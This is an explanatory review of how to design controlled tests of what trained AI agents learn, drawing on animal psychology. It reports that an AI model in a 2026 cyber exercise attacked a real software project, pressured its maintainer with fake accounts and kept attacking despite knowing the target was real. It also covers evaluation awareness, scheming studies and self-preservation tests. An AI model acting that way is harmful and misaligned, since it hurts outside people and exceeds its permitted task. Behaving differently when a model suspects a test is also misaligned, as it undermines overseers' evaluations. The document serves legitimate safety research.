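Another part of the training program, called the opponent, searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores moved cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so the opponent should select more of those levels, even if nobody knows in advance what the proxy is. If training brings regret below 0.01 in every level, the agent's average will be within 0.01 of the best possible in any mixture of those levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

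Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid mazes: one where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless enough of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. The share needed was about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

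In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best method stored high-regret levels, altered them slightly to produce similar ones, and solved each level to find its true maximum reward. It was robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Developers usually can't calculate the highest possible reward in a level, so a more realistic method uses the highest reward the agent has earned there so far. This method failed in keys and chests because agents rarely earned a high reward by chance when there were few chests. The program therefore underestimated how much better the agents could do and neglected the levels that mattered. One regret-based method did worse in this game than ordinary training.

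The tests had good controls. Some mazes had no path to the cheese, so even a perfect agent couldn't get the maximum score, but the scores of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels showed what was achievable. Agents that failed the tests still did well in ordinary levels and at pursuing the proxy goal, so they hadn't lost their skill. The researchers also tested some agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze. An agent could reach the cheese in some positions and miss it in others, which a single average would not have shown.

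The method can find only levels that the training program can produce. When none of the original levels was distinguishing, it worked only if its small changes could create distinguishing ones. It also needs a correct reward in those levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that reward. Their program compared CoinRun's training levels with 50 unrewarded levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, against 55.50% for a program that only moved right. The company Aligned AI owns the algorithm and has not made it public. One game is little evidence that the algorithm would find the right alternatives elsewhere.

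## Cue conflicts in language-model agents

The researchers who trained the CoinRun agents knew which cues they had confounded, because their own program placed the coin. An outside experimenter testing a language model usually lacks this knowledge, because the model has learned from an enormous body of text and from later rounds of training that developers rarely describe in full. The experimenter can add a further stage of training and choose the cues in it, or test the finished model and try to work out afterwards what it was responding to.

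### Tags that set off a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, a web search tool and a Python interpreter for running code. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where code can help. The reward depended only on the final answer.

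In each training run, the researchers attached one irrelevant tag to every question of one kind. Three tags, used on factual questions, suggested looking something up: a source label reading "WEB_INDEX_742", the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer markers, which is common in systems that search. Three others, used on maths problems, suggested programming, such as the word "CODE". The tag and the kind of question were fully confounded, so an agent could learn to search either when a question asked for a fact or when it saw the tag.

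For the conflict test, the researchers added the search tags to new maths problems and compared each problem with and without its tag. DeepMath contains hard problems, and GSM8K contains school-level ones.

| Tag on the factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath, without and with the tag | Searches on GSM8K, without and with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| "WEB_INDEX_742" | 2.7%, 22.6% | 0.9%, 40.1% |
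| Answer markers | 1.7%, 23.4% | 0.0%, 9.5% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 21.3% |

All three tags gained partial control over searching. In agents trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag raised searching by less than two percentage points.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the effect of the "WEB_INDEX_742" tag. On GSM8K, the tag raised searching by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, because the agent could search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

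The programming tags did not make the agents run Python on factual questions more often than untagged training did. Yang and colleagues think that a tag gains control only over a tool the agent has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. But the agents may have differed in how much they gained from using the tool, not just in how well they could use it. Starting with an agent already good at using Python would help to distinguish these explanations. The programming tags should then gain control if skill is what matters, but not if improvement during training is what matters.

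The researchers also swapped the tags. Programming tags on factual questions raised searching on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, and search tags on maths problems did not clearly raise Python use. So a tag seems to affect tool use only if it has a suitable meaning, which the model must have picked up from its earlier training, and the tool proved useful while the tag was present. The meaning alone did very little, since the original model almost never searched, with or without a tag.

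Yang and colleagues also weakened the confounding for the answer markers. When one in five of the marked training questions was a maths problem, the markers still raised searching on DeepMath by about 12 points. When three in ten were, the effect disappeared. Far fewer conflicts had been enough in CoinRun, perhaps because the agent lost its reward if it ran past a moved coin, whereas a needless search carried no penalty if the answer was right. However, Yang and colleagues used only one seed for each training run, so the exact proportion at which the effect disappeared could be due to chance. The main result is more reliable because three different tags produced it.

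Finally, the researchers subtracted half a point for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. Searching on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy held up. The agents may have kept the association, much as rats on an omission schedule pressed the lever less but went on sniffing it. An experimenter could test this by giving the agents a lookup tool that the penalty had never covered, such as an offline encyclopedia.

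### Grids of equal difficulty

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B without training it further. They examined its internal activity and tested how it moved through text grids when prompted to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible.

The agent did worse on harder grids. It chose a best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids but 79% on 15-by-15 ones, and its accuracy fell from 100% on open grids to 67% in the densest mazes. So if an experimenter moved the target and the agent did worse, the new route might just have been harder to find. To rule this out, the researchers changed each grid in ways that kept its size, wall density and shortest-route length the same. They reflected it, rotated it by 90°, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the target. If the agent did worse after such a change, its performance must have depended on something other than the route's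 difficulty, such as a habit of moving right.

Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes made a significant difference. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent relied on task-relevant information, not incidental features of the grids. But their comparison could miss a bias. Suppose the agent moves right more readily than left. Reflecting a grid would hurt its performance if the target had been on the right and help if the target had been on the left. If the random grids included about as many of each, these effects would cancel. Sorting the grids by the direction of the target would reveal such a bias.

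Keeping difficulty constant also doesn't put any cues in conflict, since the same letter marked the target in every grid. The researchers came closer to a conflict by adding keys. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves brought it closer to the key. In a third grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the agent picked it up in 67% of attempts.

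These figures need baselines. Some wasted moves would bring the agent closer to any given square, so the 75% should be compared with the figure for a meaningless symbol in the same place. For the third grid, the researchers ran a matching version without a key, which could show how often the agent takes that route anyway. They report the agent's success and accuracy in that version, and how much its routes overlapped with those in the version with the key, but not how often it took the route in question.

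Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The instructions in the prompt may also explain the behavior. They stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and the researchers used the same prompt for the grids with no door. The researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the key a neutral name, such as "token", while keeping the instructions. If the agent still went out of its way to collect tokens, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

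The researchers also used the maps they had read from the model's internal activity to sort its mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the grid had matched the map. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for the target but misreading the grid. However, moves that were wrong according to the map were usually right in the real grid (61% of the time on the largest grids and 87% on the smallest). The model must therefore have had information that the maps lacked, so some of the 58% may be coincidence.

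### Ability and effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) developed a more general way to tell whether an agent can't do something or isn't trying. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks involving simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but readings typically had a random error of about 10%, so it needed several to estimate a block's height well.

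The researchers first gave each model the job of estimating one block's height and nothing else, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers to see how tall they would be, on average, if the model chose its blocks using estimates that good. This gave them the height the model should reach if it used its full ability. They defined goal-directedness as:

*GD* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

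Here *R* is the model's actual average result, *R*₀ is the result of choosing at random, and *R*\* is the result predicted if the model fully used its ability. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the prediction is 18 and the model's towers average 17, its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then took only one reading of each. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still much worse than its measuring ability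 allowed.

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small task. If the model makes too little effort there too, the prediction will be too low and the score too high. A low score could also mean that the model doesn't know how to combine the steps. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

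Unlike the maze experiments, this one has no second target, so it measures how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt but not what it pursues instead. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. This would compete with careful measuring, much as an animal's need to save energy competes with its search for food. A conflict test could check this by offering a single action that returns the average of 20 readings. A model that had been keeping its output short should now measure accurately, while one that had not seen the need for accuracy should make little use of the new action.

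### What a rat doesn't bring to the maze

Experimenters know most of a laboratory rat's past. A language model's response to a key, however, could come from its original training text, later training or the prompt, and experimenters can't tell which from its behaviour alone. Yang and colleagues tested their model before and after the training stage they controlled, so they could attribute the change to that stage, but they could not trace where the tags had got their meaning.

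An experimenter also can't tell a rat what to do, but can prompt a language model. The prompt makes training on each new task unnecessary, though it also adds a cue. A model that does what the prompt asks may be following the instruction, or it may be doing what it would have done anyway. The useless keys are a rough test of which explanation is right.

Small changes in wording can affect a language model as much as moving a landmark affects an animal. Yang and colleagues changed an agent's use of tools with a single label, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how much a model flatters or agrees with the user. An experimenter who rewrites a prompt to change the goal may therefore accidentally change other cues.

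### When the model may recognize the test

Whyte could schedule probe trials so that rats couldn't predict them. But a language model may recognize a test from its content, because its training text describes how laboratories test models.

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

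In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers stopped the model just before it submitted the code and inserted up to 16 statements into its summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

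The model's answers did not match its behavior. With about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A researcher who relied on the model's answers would have badly underestimated the risk. However, the edited summaries still described the work leading up to the attack, so the model may have persisted partly because it was following its earlier plan.

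Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also mentioned in their written reasoning far more often that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Their lower rates could therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

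Recognition can also bias a test the other way, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated that its tool results were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model calls the situation simulated. Mythos 5 had also called a real person simulated, often for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

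Written reasoning is an imperfect measure of whether a model recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters for a pattern of internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary conversations. In each model's best layer, a random test question scored higher on this pattern than a random conversation at least 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the pattern barely predicted which responses gave such a sign. The 2% figure for Mythos 5 may therefore be too low.

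The internal pattern also has a confound, because it may partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and conversations. When Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the activity of several models towards the test end of the pattern, the models mentioned being tested more often, so the pattern is related to recognizing tests. Versions of the Olmo 3 models from each stage of training are public. The pattern was present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions, and it became clearer in the next stage. Published versions like these let researchers find out when a model learned a cue, which they can't do with most commercial models.

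To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to change recognition and keep the task the same. Two studies have tried this in opposite directions:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note telling models that the prompt was part of a test. The study was about bias in answers to a question that came with a note about a donation. It argues that the note should have made no difference if the models had already been treating the question as a test, and concludes that hidden recognition probably didn't cause the bias. But a model that only suspected a test might still change its answer once it was told.
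- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the internal activity linked to recognition. If models had been hiding a preference for their own survival, they should then have shown it more often, but neither of the two models tested this way did. The researchers couldn't do the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned being tested most often (42.6%) and showed a low rate of self-preservation (12.7%). It may really have had little such bias, or it may have behaved better because it recognized the test.

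A model may behave differently in a test because it is doing what it thinks the researchers want, not because it is hiding something. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, seemed better at detecting signs of a test. In GPT-OSS-20B, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised test recognition about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Sycophancy is therefore a plausible explanation, but testing it would require varying what the researchers seem to want. If some prompts implied that they wanted good behaviour and others bad, a model trying to please them should change its behaviour to match, while one hiding a goal to avoid being retrained should behave well in both cases.

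## Controls and rules of interpretation for testing a trained agent

Several experiments on artificial agents left open a question that one more comparison could have settled. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could have measured how often their agent took the same route when there was no key on it. Experimenters can spot missing comparisons before running a test by writing down what each explanation predicts.

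### A worked example

A maze shaped like a plus sign sits inside a larger grid with coloured marks along its border. The agent sees the whole grid from above and can step forward or turn left or right. In training it starts at the end of the south arm, facing north, and finds its reward in the last cell of the east arm, beside a red block. A wall closes the arm opposite the start, so the agent has to go east or west.

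After enough training it goes straight to the reward. Like the rat in the T-maze, it may have learned to turn right, to head east, to go to that cell of the larger grid, or to approach the red block. The experimenter plans three unrewarded probes:

- Probe A starts the agent from the north arm, facing south.
- Probe B starts it from the south, after the maze and block have moved east until the old reward cell lies at the end of the west arm.
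- Probe C puts the maze back and moves the block to the west arm.

| What the agent learned | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | West | East | East |
| Head east | East | East | East |
| Go to the old reward cell | East | West | East |
| Approach the red block | East | East | West |

Suppose the agent goes east, west and east, exactly as a place strategy predicts. Agents sometimes slip, so suppose also that on 10% of probes, independently each time, an agent enters the arm its strategy does not predict. The probability of seeing east, west, east is then:

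- place: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729
- direction: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081
- turn: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009
- beacon: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

If the experimenter thought the four equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives place a probability equal to its share of the total:

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.081 + 0.009 + 0.009) = 0.729 / 0.828 ≈ 0.88

Direction has most of the remaining probability, about 0.10. An error rate of 20% would lower the probability of place to 0.73. If earlier experiments had made direction 70% likely and the others 10% each, the probability of place would be only 0.55.

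The bigger weakness is that the total includes only the explanations the experimenter thought of. Suppose a blue mark on the border lies directly above the old reward cell, and the agent learned to enter whichever arm ends below it. That agent would go east in Probe A, west in Probe B (because the maze has moved and the mark has not) and east in Probe C. Its probability of producing the observed pattern is also 0.729, so with five initially equally likely candidates, the probability of the place explanation drops to 0.729 / 1.557 ≈ 0.47. Repeating the three probes would not help, because the two explanations predict the same arm in each one, so the experimenter has to move the blue mark to distinguish them.

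Psychologists have gone decades without an experiment that could separate two explanations of the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber recount that dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity could also be the default response to long shocks, which an animal learns to suppress when it finds that it has control. Both accounts fitted every shock experiment until experimenters silenced part of the brain in rats that could end the shocks. The rats still learned to end them but were passive later, which supports the second account.

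The table also omits an agent that weighs all four cues equally and goes where most of them point. Only one cue points west in each probe, so this agent would go east all three times and look like a direction learner. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can run a fourth probe, starting the agent from the north in the shifted maze with the block in the west arm. Turn, place and beacon then point west, and only direction points east. If the agent that went east, west, east also goes west here, the probability of place rises to 0.96 among the original four candidates. But following the blue mark would also lead west, so that explanation remains exactly as likely as place.

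### Controls for the probes

An experimenter should measure the error rate with an unshifted comparison, an unrewarded probe with the maze, block and start as they were in training. If agents go west in three of ten such probes, going west in Probe B means little. The comparison also shows what agents do just because the reward is missing, such as leaving the arm to try the other one. In the first of their 2008 experiments, Hamilton and colleagues shifted the pool for only half their rats. By the end of training, the two groups took 2.44 and 2.41 seconds to reach the platform, so a difference in skill can't explain why they searched in different places.

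The experimenters trained half the rats in each group with the pool in one position and half with it in the other, and they used the two release points equally often in the probes. If one side of the room had been warmer or brighter, this counterbalancing would have kept its effect on the rats from being mistaken for a strategy. Artificial agents can have side preferences too. A program that picks the highest-scoring action may settle ties by taking the first one on its list, so an agent that scores both directions equally would always go the same way. Training half the agents in a mirror image of the maze, with the reward in the west arm, controls for this. In mirrored probes, a place learner should go west, east, west, while an agent with a fixed bias towards the east would go east every time.

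Moving the maze also makes it unfamiliar, which could itself change the agent's behavior. An agent might head east in familiar layouts but pick an arm at random whenever the maze is out of position. It would produce east, west, east with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, and adding it to the original four candidates lowers the posterior probability of place learning to 0.59. To rule it out, the experimenter can shift the maze the same distance west, a change that is just as novel but does not put the original candidates in conflict. The old reward cell then lies beyond the end of the east arm, so a place learner should still go east, as should the other three. If agents often go west, the move itself has disrupted them. For Probe C, the experimenter can leave the red block where it was and put a grey one in the west arm, to check whether the agent is drawn to anything new.

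An ability check, such as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's step counts, helps distinguish an agent that has lost a skill from one that is pursuing a different target. An agent that bumps into walls before drifting into the west arm has not shown a preference for it. Arghal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting their agent see the whole grid. When language-model agents saw only part of a grid, even leading models kept doubling back, which made it hard to tell whether they were navigating poorly or not pursuing the target.

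An agent with a memory can still learn during probes after its weights are frozen. If it finds the old reward cell empty in Probe A, it may avoid that cell in Probe B, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had never used place. The same problem arises with a language-model agent that can reread its earlier attempts. Each probe should therefore use a fresh copy of the agent, with its memory as it was at the end of training.

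The agent must also be able to detect each cue about equally well. If the program shrinks the picture until the red block disappears, as it did with many of the lines in Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent will seem to prefer place no matter what it has learned. A cue can also be too noticeable. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe tests in which an experimenter carried a treat in a container, left the treat behind a screen and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them. In the grid, the experimenter could train some new agents with only the block marking the reward and others with only the place marking it, then adjust the block's size until both groups learn equally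 fast.

Finally, the experimenter should record more than the first arm entered. Hamilton and colleagues also recorded how soon each rat reached the area around each location, how long it stayed, how often it crossed the exact spot and how far away it was on average. Townsend and Smith's videos of rats around a lever show how much one automatic count can miss. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can also read the probability that the policy gives each action at the junction. Two agents that go east with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 may make the same choice in a single probe, but only the second has a clear preference.

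### One network is one subject

Suppose the experimenter trains 20 agents from different seeds, and 15 of them go west in Probe B. If each agent had been equally likely to enter either arm, the probability of 15 or more going west would be:

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

Here C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 agents out of 20. The probability is one-sided because it counts only results in which 15 or more agents go west. This is appropriate if the experimenter predicted west before seeing the results. Otherwise, 15 or more agents going east would have been just as striking, and the probability doubles to 0.041.

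Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the preference is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share of such agents that would go west runs from about 51% to 91%. The five agents that went east also need explaining. They may have learned a direction, in which case the training method produces at least two kinds of agent.

Now suppose one agent runs 1,000 episodes and goes west in 750. That is overwhelming evidence about this agent, but the 1,000 episodes are repeated measures of one subject. For *k* agents with *n* episodes each, the standard error of the average share going west is:

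√(*σ*²ᵦ / *k* + *σ*²ᵥᵥ / (*kn*))

The first variance, *σ*²ᵦ, measures how much agents differ from one another, and the second, *σ*²ᵥᵥ, measures how much each agent varies between episodes. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If the agents' shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, testing one agent for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of about 0.30. Splitting the same 1,000 episodes evenly among twenty agents gives about 0.07. Testing twenty copies of one network would be no better than testing one, because the copies would not differ from one another.

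*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual three-dimensional laboratory in which agents take tests modelled on animal experiments. In one test, an agent has to press a button to release food. The researchers used a learning program called Dreamer-v3 to train one agent directly on this task and another through a series of easier stages, then tested each for 100 episodes. The agent trained in stages did better, and chance alone would produce such a difference with a probability of 0.036. But this calculation treats episodes as the subjects, so it shows only that one trained network probably outperformed the other. Repeating the training with different random seeds could reverse the order, so the result doesn't establish which training method is better.

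An experimenter testing a large commercial model usually has only one network to test, so the conclusion should be about that model, not about what its training method generally produces.

### Reading the pattern

If an agent goes east, west, east, it followed place rather than the other listed cues where they disagreed. It may still have learned about the block, as Packard and McGaugh's rats remembered the place while they repeated a turn. The experimenter can check by moving the maze far from the old reward cell and putting the block in a randomly chosen arm. An agent that reaches the block much more often than half the time has learned about it too.

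Failing that test would not prove the opposite. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands. Similarly, an agent may fail to follow the block in a distant maze because the strange surroundings disrupt it. Success can also mislead, because an agent can pass a test by a method the experimenter did not intend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single test as proof either way. Its example is a language model that can't answer in the required format but assigns a higher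 probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Firestone applies the distinction to image classifiers that label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose textures no longer matched the objects, the networks began to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but their original training had never required it. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that networks of this design can learn to use shape, since the new training may have given them that ability. To find out whether the original networks could use shape, researchers have to test them without further training.

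A result also holds only for the conditions tested. Rats in a plus-maze can change strategy with practice, and rats in a pool changed theirs when the water hid most of the wall. The experimenter should therefore test copies of the agent saved at several stages of training, and vary features such as the number of border marks and the size of the block. The experimenter can make a broader claim if the agent chooses by place at every stage and with every arrangement, but should state the limit if it does so only late in training.

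Experimenters can also strengthen the evidence by looking for a pattern of errors that only one explanation predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes signature testing, a proposal by Taylor and colleagues to examine a subject's mistakes, limits and biases as well as its successes. In the grid, the experimenter could shift the maze a little less than in Probe B, so that the old reward cell lies halfway along the west arm. A place learner should stop there, in a corridor where no agent has ever found a reward. An agent that goes west for some other reason has no cause to stop before the end.

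### Where agents differ from animals

Being able to copy and reset a trained agent removes some of the hardest problems in animal research. Vadher and colleagues could not rule out that their rats had got used to missing landmarks, because the same rats took one test after another. An artificial agent can be reset before each probe, so that every probe is its first. An experimenter can also train one copy of an agent further with the block moved, give another copy the same amount of ordinary training, and compare them. The copies' histories differ only in that further training, so they are more closely matched than any two rats.

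A program can store every picture an agent receives in training, so the experimenter can search for episodes in which the cues disagreed by accident. Even a few such episodes could affect what the agent learns, as the moved coins did in CoinRun. Outside researchers seldom have these records for commercial language models.

Artificial agents share no evolutionary history with animals. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, so when both use tools, it is reasonable to suspect that they inherited similar abilities. The ancestors of scrub jays and cuttlefish separated more than 550 million years ago, yet both seem to remember what they ate, where and when. According to the encyclopedia, they may have evolved this ability separately because both live with unreliable food supplies. A neural network might also arrive at a solution similar to an animal's because it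 faces a similar task, but the experimenter has to show this for each kind of network. A language model may instead resemble people because it learned from what people wrote.

The subject of an experiment is also harder to define when it is an artificial agent than when it is an animal. A rat is the same animal in the maze and in its cage, but *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that an artificial agent's instructions, tools, memory system and safety training can all change how it appears to behave. A result for a language model with one set of instructions may not hold for the same model with another. Experimenters should therefore describe all of these components and treat a change of instructions as a new condition.

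### Should AI evaluation borrow from animal psychology?

The best argument for borrowing controls from animal psychology is that animal psychologists have already made many of the mistakes that AI researchers now risk. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged its abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that the horse failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if it could not see the questioner's face. It had been using small, unintended changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping.

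Research on babies shows why one good control may not be enough. In a 2007 experiment that Mitchell describes, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the babies reached for the helper. The experimenters had ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after it was helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original researchers responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

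*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about research on scheming, in which an AI system would covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported impressive examples, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not measure how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

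Some of the scheming studies that Summerfield and colleagues review have comparable gaps. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The result can't show that models hide their abilities for reasons of their own, because a model that was only following instructions would do the same. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a harmless version of experiments in which a model wavers between finishing a task and letting itself be shut down. The new version would have the same structure, but the model would have to recommend one dessert after learning that another was better. If it wavers just as much, conflicting instructions may explain the behaviour without a wish to survive.

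That control would take little effort and make the original result much easier to interpret. The complaint that the evidence comes from contrived stories is weaker now that Mythos 5 has attacked a real software project, but the complaint about missing comparisons still applies to any study without them. Summerfield and colleagues accept one objection to their own analogy, that apes did not become more capable every few months. Running every possible control could delay a warning until it no longer matters. The group thinks researchers had put too much emphasis on speed, but accepts that some findings should be released early.

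The Animal-AI work shows the benefits and limits of borrowing tasks directly from animal research. Its main set of 900 tasks includes radial mazes, hidden food and objects that an agent must use as tools. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues compared trained agents with 59 children aged 6 to 10, with agents that acted at random, and with a short hand-written program that steered towards visible food. The random agents provide a chance baseline, which is hard to calculate for complicated tasks. The hand-written program would have come 27th in a competition with 64 places, just behind Dreamer-v3, a much more sophisticated learner, in 25th. When simple rules score nearly as well as a learner, the score is weak evidence of what the learner knows. A researcher would need conflict tests to find out, and these are easy to build in the same virtual laboratory.

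Firestone objects to the earlier Animal-AI competition's aim of keeping its tests as close as possible to those for animals. Identical tests can be unfair because the subjects face different limits. A rat works for water and a child for stickers, so an experimenter studying how both learn from rewards should not give them the same reward. Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or using different materials to test the same thing in each. In one experiment, machines labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The labels looked bizarre, but when researchers made people choose from the machines' list, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

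Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested people and the leading models of the time on puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one coloured grid into another. They asked for the rule as well as the answer. Mitchell, who took part in the study, reports that when models answered a text version correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers used to represent colours. With pictures, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but misjudged the size of the grid and got the answer wrong. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the intended rules with text and understated it with pictures.

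There are also reasons to be cautious about the animal research itself. In a survey of 210 animal cognition researchers, reported in the encyclopedia, nearly four in five disagreed that the field had done enough replications. The median researcher expected to publish 80% of their studies, and several said they left out negative or uninteresting results. Animal studies also often have few subjects, as many of the maze experiments did. AI researchers can run more replications and use larger samples, since repeating an experiment with 20 more seeds may take only computing time.

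The concepts of animal learning research may apply less well to AI than its controls do. A word such as "habit" carries assumptions about brains and evolution that may not hold for a neural network. Researchers can also err by scoring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Beger and colleagues avoided this by testing people on the same puzzles, and found that people did not always state the intended rule either.

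Psychologists disagree about how to choose between a simple and a sophisticated explanation. Summerfield and colleagues favour parsimony, meaning that researchers should not credit an agent with complex thought if a simpler process would explain its behaviour. The encyclopedia sets out the objection that "the animal only learned an association" is a claim about how the animal works, and needs evidence just as "the animal understands causes" does. Such a claim differs from the statistical assumption that a treatment has no effect until the data show otherwise, which researchers have good reason to make. The objection is sound, and it applies to the grid. A simple explanation of the agent's westward turn in Probe B is that moving the maze confused it, but this explanation needs evidence too. It predicts that agents will also go astray when the maze moves the other way, and the experimenter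 can run that probe and count how many do.
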